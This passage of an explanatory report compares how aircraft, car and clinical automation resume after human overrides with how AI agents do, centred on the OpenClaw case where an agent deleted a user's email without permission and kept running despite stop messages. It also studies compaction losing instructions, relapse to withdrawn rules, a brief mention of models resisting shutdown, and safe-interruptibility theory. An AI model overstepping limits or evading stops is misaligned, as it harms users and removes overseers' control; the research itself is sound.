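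It also matters whether the system returns to a ready state or starts moving again. A truck's brake assistant that comes back on does nothing until it detects an obstacle, and a reopened valve on a safety injection tank releases no water while the reactor's pressure is high. A press that restarts moves at once. But if the trigger is still present, a system that returns to a ready state acts as soon as it is ready. MCAS did this on the accident flights, and a brake assistant would do the same if its sensor kept signaling an obstacle that wasn't there.

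Of these reset conditions, timers give the weakest evidence that the original problem has gone, since it may last longer than five or fifteen minutes. They are useful mainly because people forget to turn the automation back on, and they work best when resuming too early does little harm. The nuclear rule relies on measurements of the plant instead, which is better if the measurements are right.

By these criteria, the original MCAS had little justification for restarting when a pilot released a switch. It was more dangerous active than inactive, and a crew that forgot to turn it back on would have lost little. Releasing the switch also gave the software no information about the angle of attack. The reset condition in the redesigned software is closer to how the nuclear rule treats a bypass.

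## How do people respond to a system that keeps coming back?

Doctors who have dismissed a warning from clinical software usually dismiss it again when it reappears. Drivers are harder to study because researchers can check whether a car's lane keeping is on but rarely know how often the driver has switched it off. Researchers mostly count overrides and switched-off functions, which is easier than determining whether anyone was hurt.

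### Warnings a doctor has already dismissed

Electronic health records show alerts when a doctor prescribes drugs that interact, and reminders when a patient is due for a test or vaccine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed three and a half years of these messages at a network of health centers in and around New York City. The 112 primary care clinicians in the study received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A message counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

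What clinicians did with a repeat depended heavily on what they had done the first time:

| | Repeats overridden if the clinician overrode the first one | Repeats overridden if the clinician accepted the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Drug alerts | 99.9% | 58.4% |

When a dismissed reminder came back, clinicians accepted it about one time in eight, which isn't much below the 19% of all reminders that the typical clinician accepted. When a dismissed drug alert came back, they accepted it about one time in a thousand, but they accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so repetition was probably not the main problem with those alerts.

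Overall acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Repeats made up less than 16.5% of reminders for a quarter of clinicians and more than 35.1% for another quarter. Under the model, acceptance would be about a third lower at 35.1% than at 16.5%.

This doesn't prove that repeats make clinicians less likely to accept reminders. When a doctor dismisses a vaccine reminder, the patient is still due for the vaccine, so the reminder will probably reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore see more repeats, even if the repeats had no effect on them. The researchers also had no way to check which overrides were medically right across more than a million messages.

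Ancker and colleagues also tested another explanation, that people gradually stop noticing any message they have seen for months. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccine, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and in an earlier study that they cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

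People may dismiss a message even when they agree with it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of research on hospital software, lists reasons including bad timing, a duplicate message and a known exception. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt about resuscitation, which was "not a priority" just then. A later reminder might help this person, but repeating a drug interaction warning would not help a doctor who already knows that the patient tolerates both drugs.

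A button for postponing an alert can waste time if the alert returns too soon. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed an alert about helping patients quit smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert fired again. But clinicians were much more responsive to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't. The study therefore recommends keeping the interruption but waiting longer before repeating it, or stopping after two or three tries per visit.

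Evidence on reducing alerts is less developed than evidence on how often people ignore them. In one before-and-after study, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that suppresses alerts based on each prescriber's past responses, but the supporting studies were each done at a single site and show only that the approach is feasible. If such software had learned from the New York clinicians, it might have suppressed nearly every drug alert, including the few that mattered.

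### How many drivers switch lane keeping off?

Lane keeping gently steers or brakes a car when it starts to drift out of its lane. This can feel to the driver like "tugging" at the wheel, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*. Estimates of how many drivers turn it off vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit supported by auto insurers, sends observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars brought in for service. After an early study of Hondas, it covered nine makes in 2016 (*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017) and six in 2023 (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2024). Most of the European figures come from surveys. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced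 Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) surveyed motoring-club members, mainly in Germany and Austria. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, from the British consumer group Which?, used a nationally representative sample. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on truck drivers.

| Study | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
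|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 983 US cars, 2016 | lane system off when the car came in for service | 49% |
| Cox and colleagues | 2,384 US cars, 2023 | lane system off when the car came in for service | 13% |
| MdynamiX | 13,374 responses | drivers who say they switch lane keeping off | 31% |
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | drivers who switch it off at least some of the time | 42% |
| ETSC | over 500 German truck drivers | drivers who say they turn it off | 56% |

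Someone who turns lane keeping off for one stretch of roadworks and then back on would count in the Which? survey, but an observer at a dealership would almost certainly miss it. In the 2023 dealership sample, Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the cars, and the share of cars with the system on ranged from 56% to 99% depending on the make. Some of the improvement since 2016 therefore reflects which cars the observers saw, but not all of it, because use of lane departure prevention also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo.

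Drivers most often switch lane keeping off because it annoys them. In the MdynamiX survey, 54% of drivers gave unpleasant interventions as a reason for deactivating it, 33% gave poor reliability and 28% gave unpleasant warnings. Drivers were less satisfied with lane keeping on country roads than on highways, although, according to the report, the safety gains should be largest on country roads. Half of the Which? respondents who turned lane keeping off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

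Whether people leave a warning on also depends on the kind of signal. Cox and colleagues found that visual speed warnings were on in 70% of the cars that had them, but audible ones were on in only 14%. Owners hadn't rejected every warning that was off, since at least one Mazda model left the factory with its speed warnings off, and some owners may never have looked for the setting.

How often a system acts probably also affects whether people turn it off. Only 5% of the German truck drivers said they turn off the emergency brake assistant, which seldom has reason to act, while 56% said they turn off lane keeping. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports that the few owners who turned off the car's attention monitor found its alerts annoying and too frequent. The Which? survey fits this explanation less well, since 34% of its respondents said they switch emergency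 braking off at least some of the time.

### Does turning it back on at each start raise use?

EU rules already require several functions to turn back on each time the car starts. IIHS favors the same for speed assistance in the United States, and its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) includes a test for it. The tester turns the function off, switches off the ignition, restarts the car and checks whether the function is on again.

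The evidence that people use a system more when it keeps coming back on is indirect. Cox and colleagues studied only systems that keep their last setting, because an observer can learn nothing about an owner from a function that always comes back on. Their closest comparison is between two Mazda designs. In 254 cars, a button turned lane keeping off for the current trip only, while a menu controlled the lasting setting. In 452 others, the button's setting carried over to the next trip. Lane departure prevention was on in 96% of the first group and 98% of the second.

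That result is weak evidence either way. Almost every Mazda owner left the system on, so having it come back on at each start could hardly have raised the figure. The observers also recorded the menu setting, so an owner who pressed the trip button every morning would have counted as a user.

Better evidence comes from comparing systems that are easier and harder to switch off. In the 2023 sample, lane systems that drivers controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, after adjusting for make, age, mileage and other differences. In 2016, the Volvo XC90's system, which took several menu steps to switch off, was on in 86% of cases, compared with 51% for all cars. If having to take a few extra steps once has this effect, having to repeat them on every trip should also lead some drivers to leave the system on.

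A system that keeps coming back could also push some drivers to find a more permanent way to avoid it, as the five-minute timer did with the refinery operators. Which? quotes Eileen, a 75-year-old whose new Hyundai misread speed limits and corrected her steering when she crossed the center line to get around parked cars. She had "seriously considered" getting an older car without the technology. One complaint can't show how common this is, but a driver who switched to an older car would lose every newer safety function, including the ones that had never bothered her.

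A trial could settle the question fairly easily. Researchers would give drivers the same model of car, randomly choose which cars turn lane keeping back on at each start, and log every trip for a year. The log would show how many trips people made with the function on, and whether those who kept switching it off eventually left it on or became more determined to switch it off.

### How long Tesla drivers stay away

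For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its successor, then called FSD Beta, which could also drive on city streets. Drivers often took over because they expected the car to fail, or because it did something they wouldn't have done, such as stopping for no visible reason. Some took over because they were embarrassed by how the car's driving looked to others, and some did so for their passengers' sake.

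Drivers went without the system for different lengths of time, depending on what had gone wrong. After the system handed back control for no clear reason, one driver steered for 30 seconds and turned it on again. Another stopped using it for about a month after the car braked hard on an interstate for no apparent reason and a car behind nearly hit it. A third tried each software update on the same roads and, if the car did something really bad there a few times, stopped using the system until the next update.

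The third driver had in effect chosen a software update as the reset condition, which was sensible because an update is the event most likely to have fixed the fault. Resetting at the start of a new trip would have worked less well, since the same software would have made the same mistake.

Another driver sometimes canceled the car's move back into the slower lane, knowing that it would pull out again "5 seconds later" to pass someone. Sometimes this driver turned off automatic lane changes and kept the rest of the system. Without that option, the driver would have had to choose between correcting the car repeatedly and losing all of its help.

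These interviews help identify people's reasons but are a poor guide to how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online Tesla communities, 91% of the participants were men, and many were enthusiasts who enjoyed testing the software. People who had given up on it for good were probably less likely to volunteer.

### When steering turns the assistance off

Switching off too readily has a cost as well. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on an online survey of 1,260 owners whose cars can center themselves in a lane. The four systems respond differently when the driver steers a little to one side:

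| System | While the driver steers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist | lane centering stays on and follows the driver's choice of position | it continues |
| General Motors Super Cruise | lane centering stops | it resumes by itself once the car is back in the center and the driver stops steering, sometimes after a delay |
| Tesla Autopilot | lane centering stops | the driver has to turn it on again |

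The owners watched videos of a drive past a pickup towing a trailer. When the pickup stayed close to the lane line, Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would keep driving hands-free. When it weaved, they were 48% less likely. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests people may hesitate to steer if they then have to reactivate the system "again and again".

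This is a smaller version of Herrmann's concern about emergency stops, that people put off an override if it is too hard to undo. The comparison is useful because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But the owners had chosen their own cars, and they said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at highway speed.

Most of them, whichever car they had, also thought their own system kept helping when they steered. For a Tesla or General Motors owner, this is the more dangerous mistake. A driver who nudges the car away from a truck and then relaxes may believe the car is steering when neither the car nor the driver is.

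The force itself seems to be a smaller problem in cars than it was on the 737 MAX, where crews in Boeing's simulator could no longer hold the column after repeated short trim inputs. In cars, being ready for the movement probably matters more than strength. One of the Tesla drivers said that a driver could "instantly" stop even a hard pull on the wheel. Another had an arm on the armrest when the car swerved, and the wheel bent the driver's wrist and pulled the arm away.

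### Comparing the two costs

How much safety a driver loses by permanently disabling a function depends on the function. According to research that Cox and colleagues summarize, automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane departure warnings cut lane-departure crashes by 3% to 11%. Systems that also steer reduce these crashes somewhat more. Emergency braking is a strong candidate for automatic return because it prevents many crashes and rarely bothers anyone when it works properly. The case for lane keeping is weaker, especially on country roads, where drivers like it least.

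In the New York figures, the typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders and 970 drug alerts a year. These numbers allow a rough calculation if we assume the clinician dismissed every repeated message the first time it appeared.

| | Repeats per year | Accepted after an earlier dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | about 1,100 | about 130 a year |
| Drug alerts | about 310 | about one every three years |

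Repeating the reminders looks worthwhile, at least if most of the 130 led to useful care. Repeating the drug alerts looks hard to defend, unless the one alert a clinician accepts every three years prevents something very serious. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that repeats make clinicians read other messages less carefully.

None of these studies measured both kinds of harm in the same people. The dealership observations can't show how many crashes a disabled lane system would have prevented, or how many near misses unwanted corrections caused. Ancker and colleagues counted clicks and did not track patient outcomes.

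The numbers apply poorly to AI agents, which none of these studies involved. A driver feels through the steering wheel when lane keeping resumes, and a doctor has to dismiss an alert before going on. But an agent can resume a canceled task while its user is in a meeting, and it may have sent the email or deleted the files before the user finds out. A useful study of agents would have to record how long users take to notice that a task has resumed, how much of the work they can still undo, and how often they stop it again.

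## Why do AI agents and products resume what a user has stopped?

After a user tells an AI agent to stop, it can carry on because the message reaches it late, because it no longer has the instruction, or because the message stops only part of what is running. In the best-known case, an agent lost one instruction and then kept working despite several more.

### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through messaging apps on their phones. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using it on a Mac mini to archive old email. Yue asked it to check one more inbox, which held personal mail, and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the request ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

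The agent started deleting mail without permission. Yue saw this on her phone and sent four messages in about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labeled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was too big for the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. This triggered context compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

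Every account of the incident is based on Yue's posts and screenshot, and nobody has published the agent's logs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. At a technology conference in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot targeted mail that was older than February 15 and not on a list to keep. How much mail Yue lost is unclear.

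The agent lost the instruction to wait, which was a condition Yue had set in advance. The later messages were overrides, and they also failed, though they should have worked whether or not the agent still had the first instruction.

### The words that stop OpenClaw

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told Yue about a built-in command, a message containing only "stop", that would have ended the run. OpenClaw's software checks each message against a list of such words before passing it to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the same week, shows that the list had previously contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" and the typed command "/stop". The whole message had to match one of these, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

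| Time | Yue's message | On the old list? | On the new list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | a question about what the agent was doing | no | no |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | no | yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | no | yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | no | yes |

Yue has not said which version she was running, but Willison posted the screenshot on February 23, before the new stop phrases came out in version 2026.2.24. So her messages probably went to the model as ordinary conversation. The developers at first left "do not do that" off the longer list and wrote a test to make sure it would not stop the agent, but the release notes, OpenClaw (2026), show that they had added it by the time the version came out.

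The match still has to be exact, so "stop deleting my emails" would not trigger the command. A looser match would end runs by mistake, because people also use "stop" when giving an agent work, as in "stop the newsletter going to old customers". Autopilot designers face a similar choice over how hard a pilot must push to disengage the autopilot. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people type it for too many other reasons.

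Other products also reserve exact words. According to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, Claude Tag users type "@Claude" and then a word starting with an exclamation mark to run a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session. Any other message to Claude starts a normal turn. The exclamation mark makes accidental commands unlikely, but users have to remember it even when they are panicking.

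### Stop messages that wait in a queue

A message that doesn't match the list waits until the software can give it to the model, and a setting determines how long that takes. The default is "collect", according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation that openskynet, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stored in April 2026. In this mode the software holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. If Yue had this setting, the agent would not have received any of the four messages until it had finished deleting.

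The default has since changed to "steer", which delivers a message during the run. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains when. The model works by requesting actions, known as tool calls, and an ordinary message does not interrupt a call that is already running. Suppose a user writes "leave those alone" while the agent is deleting five emails:

| How the agent deletes them | What happens after the message arrives |
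|---|---|
| five calls, one after another | The current deletion finishes, and the remaining ones don't run. |
| five calls at once | All five run. |
| one command that loops through the inbox | The command runs until it has finished, however many emails that takes. |
| a command in the background | The command keeps running even after the model has read the message. |

The third row may be the closest to Yue's case, given the comment about looping. According to the documentation, a typed request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Only the reserved commands cancel the run and report whether the cancellation worked. OpenClaw's control page now also has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools, but not all tools can stop safely.

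A queued "stop" message has no effect until the model reads it, but after that the stop may well last. This is a slow override rather than a resumption, although the two look the same to a user who has said "stop" and sees another email disappear. In contrast, the 737 MAX's trim switch stopped the stabilizer at once, but MCAS could move it again five seconds later. The China Airlines crash at Nagoya is a closer parallel to the queued message, because the automatic trim kept moving the stabilizer while the first officer was pushing against it.

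### How compaction loses an instruction

Most agents that work for hours use some form of compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual method:

1. The conversation, including every email and file the agent has read, fills most of the context window, typically 90% to 95%.
2. The software asks the model to summarize the work so far.
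3. The software discards the conversation and gives the model the summary, with an instruction to continue.
4. The model carries on with the task.

Compaction replaces earlier messages in a conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model has no record of it unless the rule is also in a file. In February 2026, OpenClaw's software compacted conversations by default and could then retry the user's original request from the summary.

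Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox and tools for listing, reading and deleting mail, and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

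The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of them. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Losing the instruction raised the risk of deletion from 8% (2 of 25 sessions) to 37% (28 of 75). The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 starting points in five ways, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference between zero and 30.

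When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 are a little worrying, since the model had just read the instruction. The compaction summary had recast the task as deleting mail, and repeating the instruction wasn't always enough to counter that.

Compaction loses instructions more often in some settings than in others. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into other long conversations, most of them stitched together from shorter ones, and the summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. In the 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. A single sentence at the start of 100,000 tokens of loosely related text is probably easier to lose than a request about a project that the user and the agent are both working on.

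In the real sessions, compaction lost 6.2% of the requests about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Most instructions to stop would belong in this last group. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also rediscover what it was building by reading its own files, but a file doesn't show that somebody asked the agent to leave it alone.

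Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary draws on the previous one. In a test where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, so newer models may do better. Salle and colleagues also found that the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not cause them to start.

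A fairly simple fix worked well in tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages, pick out any standing instructions and attach the list to every summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. In a two-choice test of whether the main model then followed them, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, where guessing would give 50%, to between 93% and 96%. Users can get some of this benefit by hand if they keep their instructions in a memory file that compaction does not touch. Yue's agent edited such a file afterwards, when it promised to record the instruction as a permanent rule.

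Compaction and MCAS's reset both happen regardless of whether the person has changed their mind, and both are easy to miss. OpenClaw announced a compaction only to users who had turned on detailed messages, though others could look up how many had occurred. But a pilot caused the reset by letting go of a switch, whereas Yue did nothing; the agent filled its context window by reading the inbox. MCAS also reset every time, so anyone who tested it with a stuck sensor would have seen the cycle within seconds. An agent, by contrast, may keep an instruction through a dozen short tests and lose it on the first long job, as happened to Yue.

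### When the goal survives the correction

An agent can also remember a correction and still return to the old plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user interrupted to add to the request, revise it or take part of it back. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions the user had just changed. Some gave answers that didn't fit the new request, and others failed to deal with what they had already done on the website. If a user says "forget the jacket" after the agent has put one in the shopping basket, the agent has to change its plan and take the jacket out.

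Interrupting was still worthwhile, because the extra messages generally improved the results, though unevenly.

Chatbots also go back to rules that a user has withdrawn. *StateWise* (2026) gave small open models formatting rules, such as using no digits or no commas, and changed them during the conversation. One model returned to an old rule on an average of 9% to 13% of the turns after a change, and the rate did not fall as the conversation went on. If each turn had an independent 10% risk, the withdrawn rule would have a 57% chance of returning at least once in eight turns.

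Reminding a model of the current rules doesn't seem to be enough to make it stop following the old ones. Putting the current rules at the top of every user message raised one model's overall success from 32% to 45%, but its relapse rate went from 9.2% to 10.1%. One training method raised the relapse rate to 26%, and another lowered it to 7.4%.

Models also get worse at following rules that haven't changed. In the same experiments, their score for following rules fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on a single instruction dropped by more than 11% as conversations grew longer, and by more than 40% when the model had to follow several instructions at once. Adding or replacing instructions midway lowered accuracy by more than 9%. Most of these conversations were about the form of an answer, where a lapse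 wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so the results don't show how often an agent would repeat a deletion.

Models also often fail to correct a wrong answer when the user objects without supplying the right one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026), Claude responded to such objections on questions that had an answer by repeating the same wrong answer in 57% to 59% of cases, and it gave a different wrong one in many of the rest. When a question had no answer and GPT had correctly said so, a challenge led it into an error 10% to 14% of the time. Making models give way more readily would therefore not solve the problem, because they already sometimes give way when they are right.

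This way of resuming is the most like MCAS, which acted again as soon as it could after every correction because the false sensor reading was still there. An agent likewise still has the goal "clear everything old" after a user blocks one command. But unlike MCAS, which could only repeat the same movement, an agent can look for another way to reach its goal. Yue's agent labeled one of its commands a "nuclear option" after gentler ones had left mail behind. A user can also explain to an agent why it should stop, which may remove the goal itself, whereas a pilot had no way to tell MCAS that the sensor was wrong.

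In some experiments models have also worked against being shut down, which is a different problem from failing to take in a correction.

### Retries, scheduled jobs and helpers

A stop command may reach an agent but miss other things it has started. OpenClaw's "/stop" ends the current run and clears the messages waiting behind it. It also stops any subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent has started for parts of the task. Its reply to the user includes the number of subagents it stopped.

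OpenClaw's "/stop" command doesn't end commands that the agent started in the background. The user has to ask the agent to end those with a separate instruction. The documented effects of "/stop" also don't include scheduled jobs. OpenClaw can run tasks at set times, and it has a "heartbeat", a regular check that starts the agent without any message from the user. If someone stops an agent during a daily 4 p.m. job that tidies a shared folder, the agent will start the job again at 4 p.m. the next day, as its settings require.

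An OpenClaw subagent can also restart the main agent when it finishes, because its report goes back to the conversation. This is useful if the user is waiting for the result. But if the user has only told the main agent in ordinary words to drop the matter, the report becomes a reset condition that the user may never see, because the software can hide such reports from the chat.

Retries can also make an agent resume a task the user has stopped. If a request to the model fails while a user's correction is waiting, OpenClaw first retries the original message, then handles the correction in a separate turn. The agent therefore tries the old task again before it reads that the user no longer wants it. Programs also resend messages to each other when they can't confirm that the first one arrived. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 fixed a case in its telephone feature where a duplicate message could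 trigger an action again.

The 737 MAX's cutout switches turned off a single motor, and an agent has no equivalent part. The closest Yue had to those switches was ending the process on the Mac mini. Unlike the switches, this left her able to repair the damage, since she could still open the mailbox and look for the deleted mail. But ending a process on one computer would not stop a job that the agent had already started somewhere else, and only someone who can get to the computer can do it.

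### Updates that turn a feature back on

People also switch off AI features in ordinary products and later find them on again. In early 2025, some Apple users reported that updates to their phones and computers had turned Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, back on. The same year, a developer complained to Microsoft that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had enabled itself in windows where it was supposed to be off. These individual complaints can't show how common the problem is or whether the companies intended it. Mozilla has made lasting settings a selling point, promising in February 2026 that choices made in Firefox's new AI settings would stay in place across updates.

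Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen, because it can follow from how the software stores "off". Suppose an update changes a feature's default from off to on:

| What the software has stored | After the update |
|---|---|
| an explicit "off" | off |
| nothing, because the user was happy with the old default | on |
| nothing, because switching the feature off deleted the setting | on |

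OpenClaw has had versions of all three. Its agents are now allowed to send messages from one chat service to another by default. Users who had explicitly forbidden this keep the ban after upgrading, but those who had left the setting blank get the new default. In February 2026 the developers also fixed a setting for showing the model's reasoning. The software had recorded "off" by deleting the setting, so later changes to the session could turn it back on. It now stores the word "off". Another fix stopped the built-in defaults from overwriting the choice of users who had explicitly set a model's reasoning to "false".

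Like a pilot releasing the trim switch, a person installing an update has a sensible reason to do so, usually security, and may not know that it also ends an override. The consequences are usually milder than in an aircraft, because updates may be months apart and switching the feature off again works as well as it did the first time. But if the feature has sent documents or messages to a company's computers, switching it off doesn't retrieve them.

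The argument for turning a car's emergency braking back on at each start is hard to apply to a writing assistant. Someone who forgets to turn the assistant back on loses only a convenience, and they can turn it on again when they miss it.

### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic has published the largest study of how people supervise agents, based on millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the research, reports that new users interrupted on 5% of turns and experienced users on 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

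People who gave the agent more freedom also stopped it more often. Someone who approves every action can prevent a mistake by saying no, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some experienced users may have changed a setting they never liked.

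At these rates, a 20-turn session has one interruption on average for a new user and almost two for an experienced one. Interrupting an agent is normal, so even a small chance that a stop fails would affect many people. The longest 0.1% of sessions also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, which leaves more time for compaction and for the user to walk away. The Decoder links this steady rise to experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

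The figures count interruptions but don't distinguish users who stopped the agent because it was doing harm from those who stopped it to add something. They also don't show how often an agent resumed the interrupted work, though the session records presumably do.

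## Should a learning system treat an override as noise, evidence or a command?

The answer depends on why the person intervened, which a machine can rarely observe. Researchers have worked out three responses mathematically. A system can treat an override as noise, giving way but learning nothing. It can treat it as evidence of what the person wants and change its plans. Or it can treat it as a command and stay stopped, whatever it has inferred about the task.

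For example, a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its path runs over an open laptop. The laptop's owner pushes the arm away.

| The arm treats the push as | When the owner lets go | On the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| noise | It returns to its path over the laptop. | It goes over the laptop again. |
| evidence | It carries on, further from the laptop. | It keeps away, if the lesson carries over. |
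| a command | It stays stopped. | It makes no trip until the owner restarts it. |

Treating the push as noise amounts to a pause, and treating it as a command amounts to a lasting stop. Treating it as evidence is closer to Herrmann's reconfiguration, because the arm keeps working but does the job differently.

### Noise: learning as if nobody will interrupt again

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that earn more. If people interrupt it while it learns, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average,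 and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

Their solution is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, with another one, such as "stand still". Once someone has pressed the button, the chance of any action is

*θ* × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − *θ*) × (its chance under the robot's own policy),

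where *θ* is the probability that the robot gives way. A robot is *safely interruptible* if the policy it learns during all these interruptions eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without them. In Orseau and Armstrong's words, it should act "as if it would never be interrupted again".

Some common learning methods already have this property and others don't. Suppose the arm can earn these rewards:

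| Route | Reward |
|---|---|
| around the laptop from the start | 0.8 |
| straight ahead, then over the laptop | 1 |
| straight ahead, then aside when the owner pushes | 0.4 |

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. After every step they update it:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × value of the next step).

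Here *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. The two methods differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, whether or not the arm takes it. Sarsa uses the action the arm takes, even if a person forces it.

If the owner pushes the arm aside nine times out of ten, Sarsa values going straight at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 (ignoring *γ*), so the arm learns to go around. Q-learning values going straight at 1, because going over the laptop would still be the best next step if nobody pushed. The arm therefore keeps heading for the laptop however often the owner pushes it away. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also give a modified Sarsa that is safely interruptible because it updates with the action its own policy would have chosen.

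Sarsa learns to send the arm around, as the owner wanted, but only because this avoids pushes. If there were a path over the far side of the laptop, out of the owner's reach and worth 0.9, Sarsa would choose that one. Pushes give the Q-learning arm no incentive to stay out of reach, because they don't lower its estimate of the direct path.

The proof requires *θ* to start below 1 and only approach 1 over time, because the arm must occasionally complete the direct path to learn its value. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an agent could still ignore 1% of stop signals in a situation it has met 10,000 times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether *θ* could rise faster and whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy gradient methods as unsafe unless modified, and developers use methods from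 that family to train language models.

A safely interruptible arm never learns to leave the laptop alone. Orseau and Armstrong would presumably accept this limitation, because they assume the designer has already given the agent a correct reward function. That assumption holds in the warehouse, since the rain is no reason to stop fetching boxes. But if the owner pushes the arm because coffee near a laptop is a bad idea, the reward is wrong and someone has to change it. Treating overrides as noise therefore makes sense when the reason for them lies outside the task.

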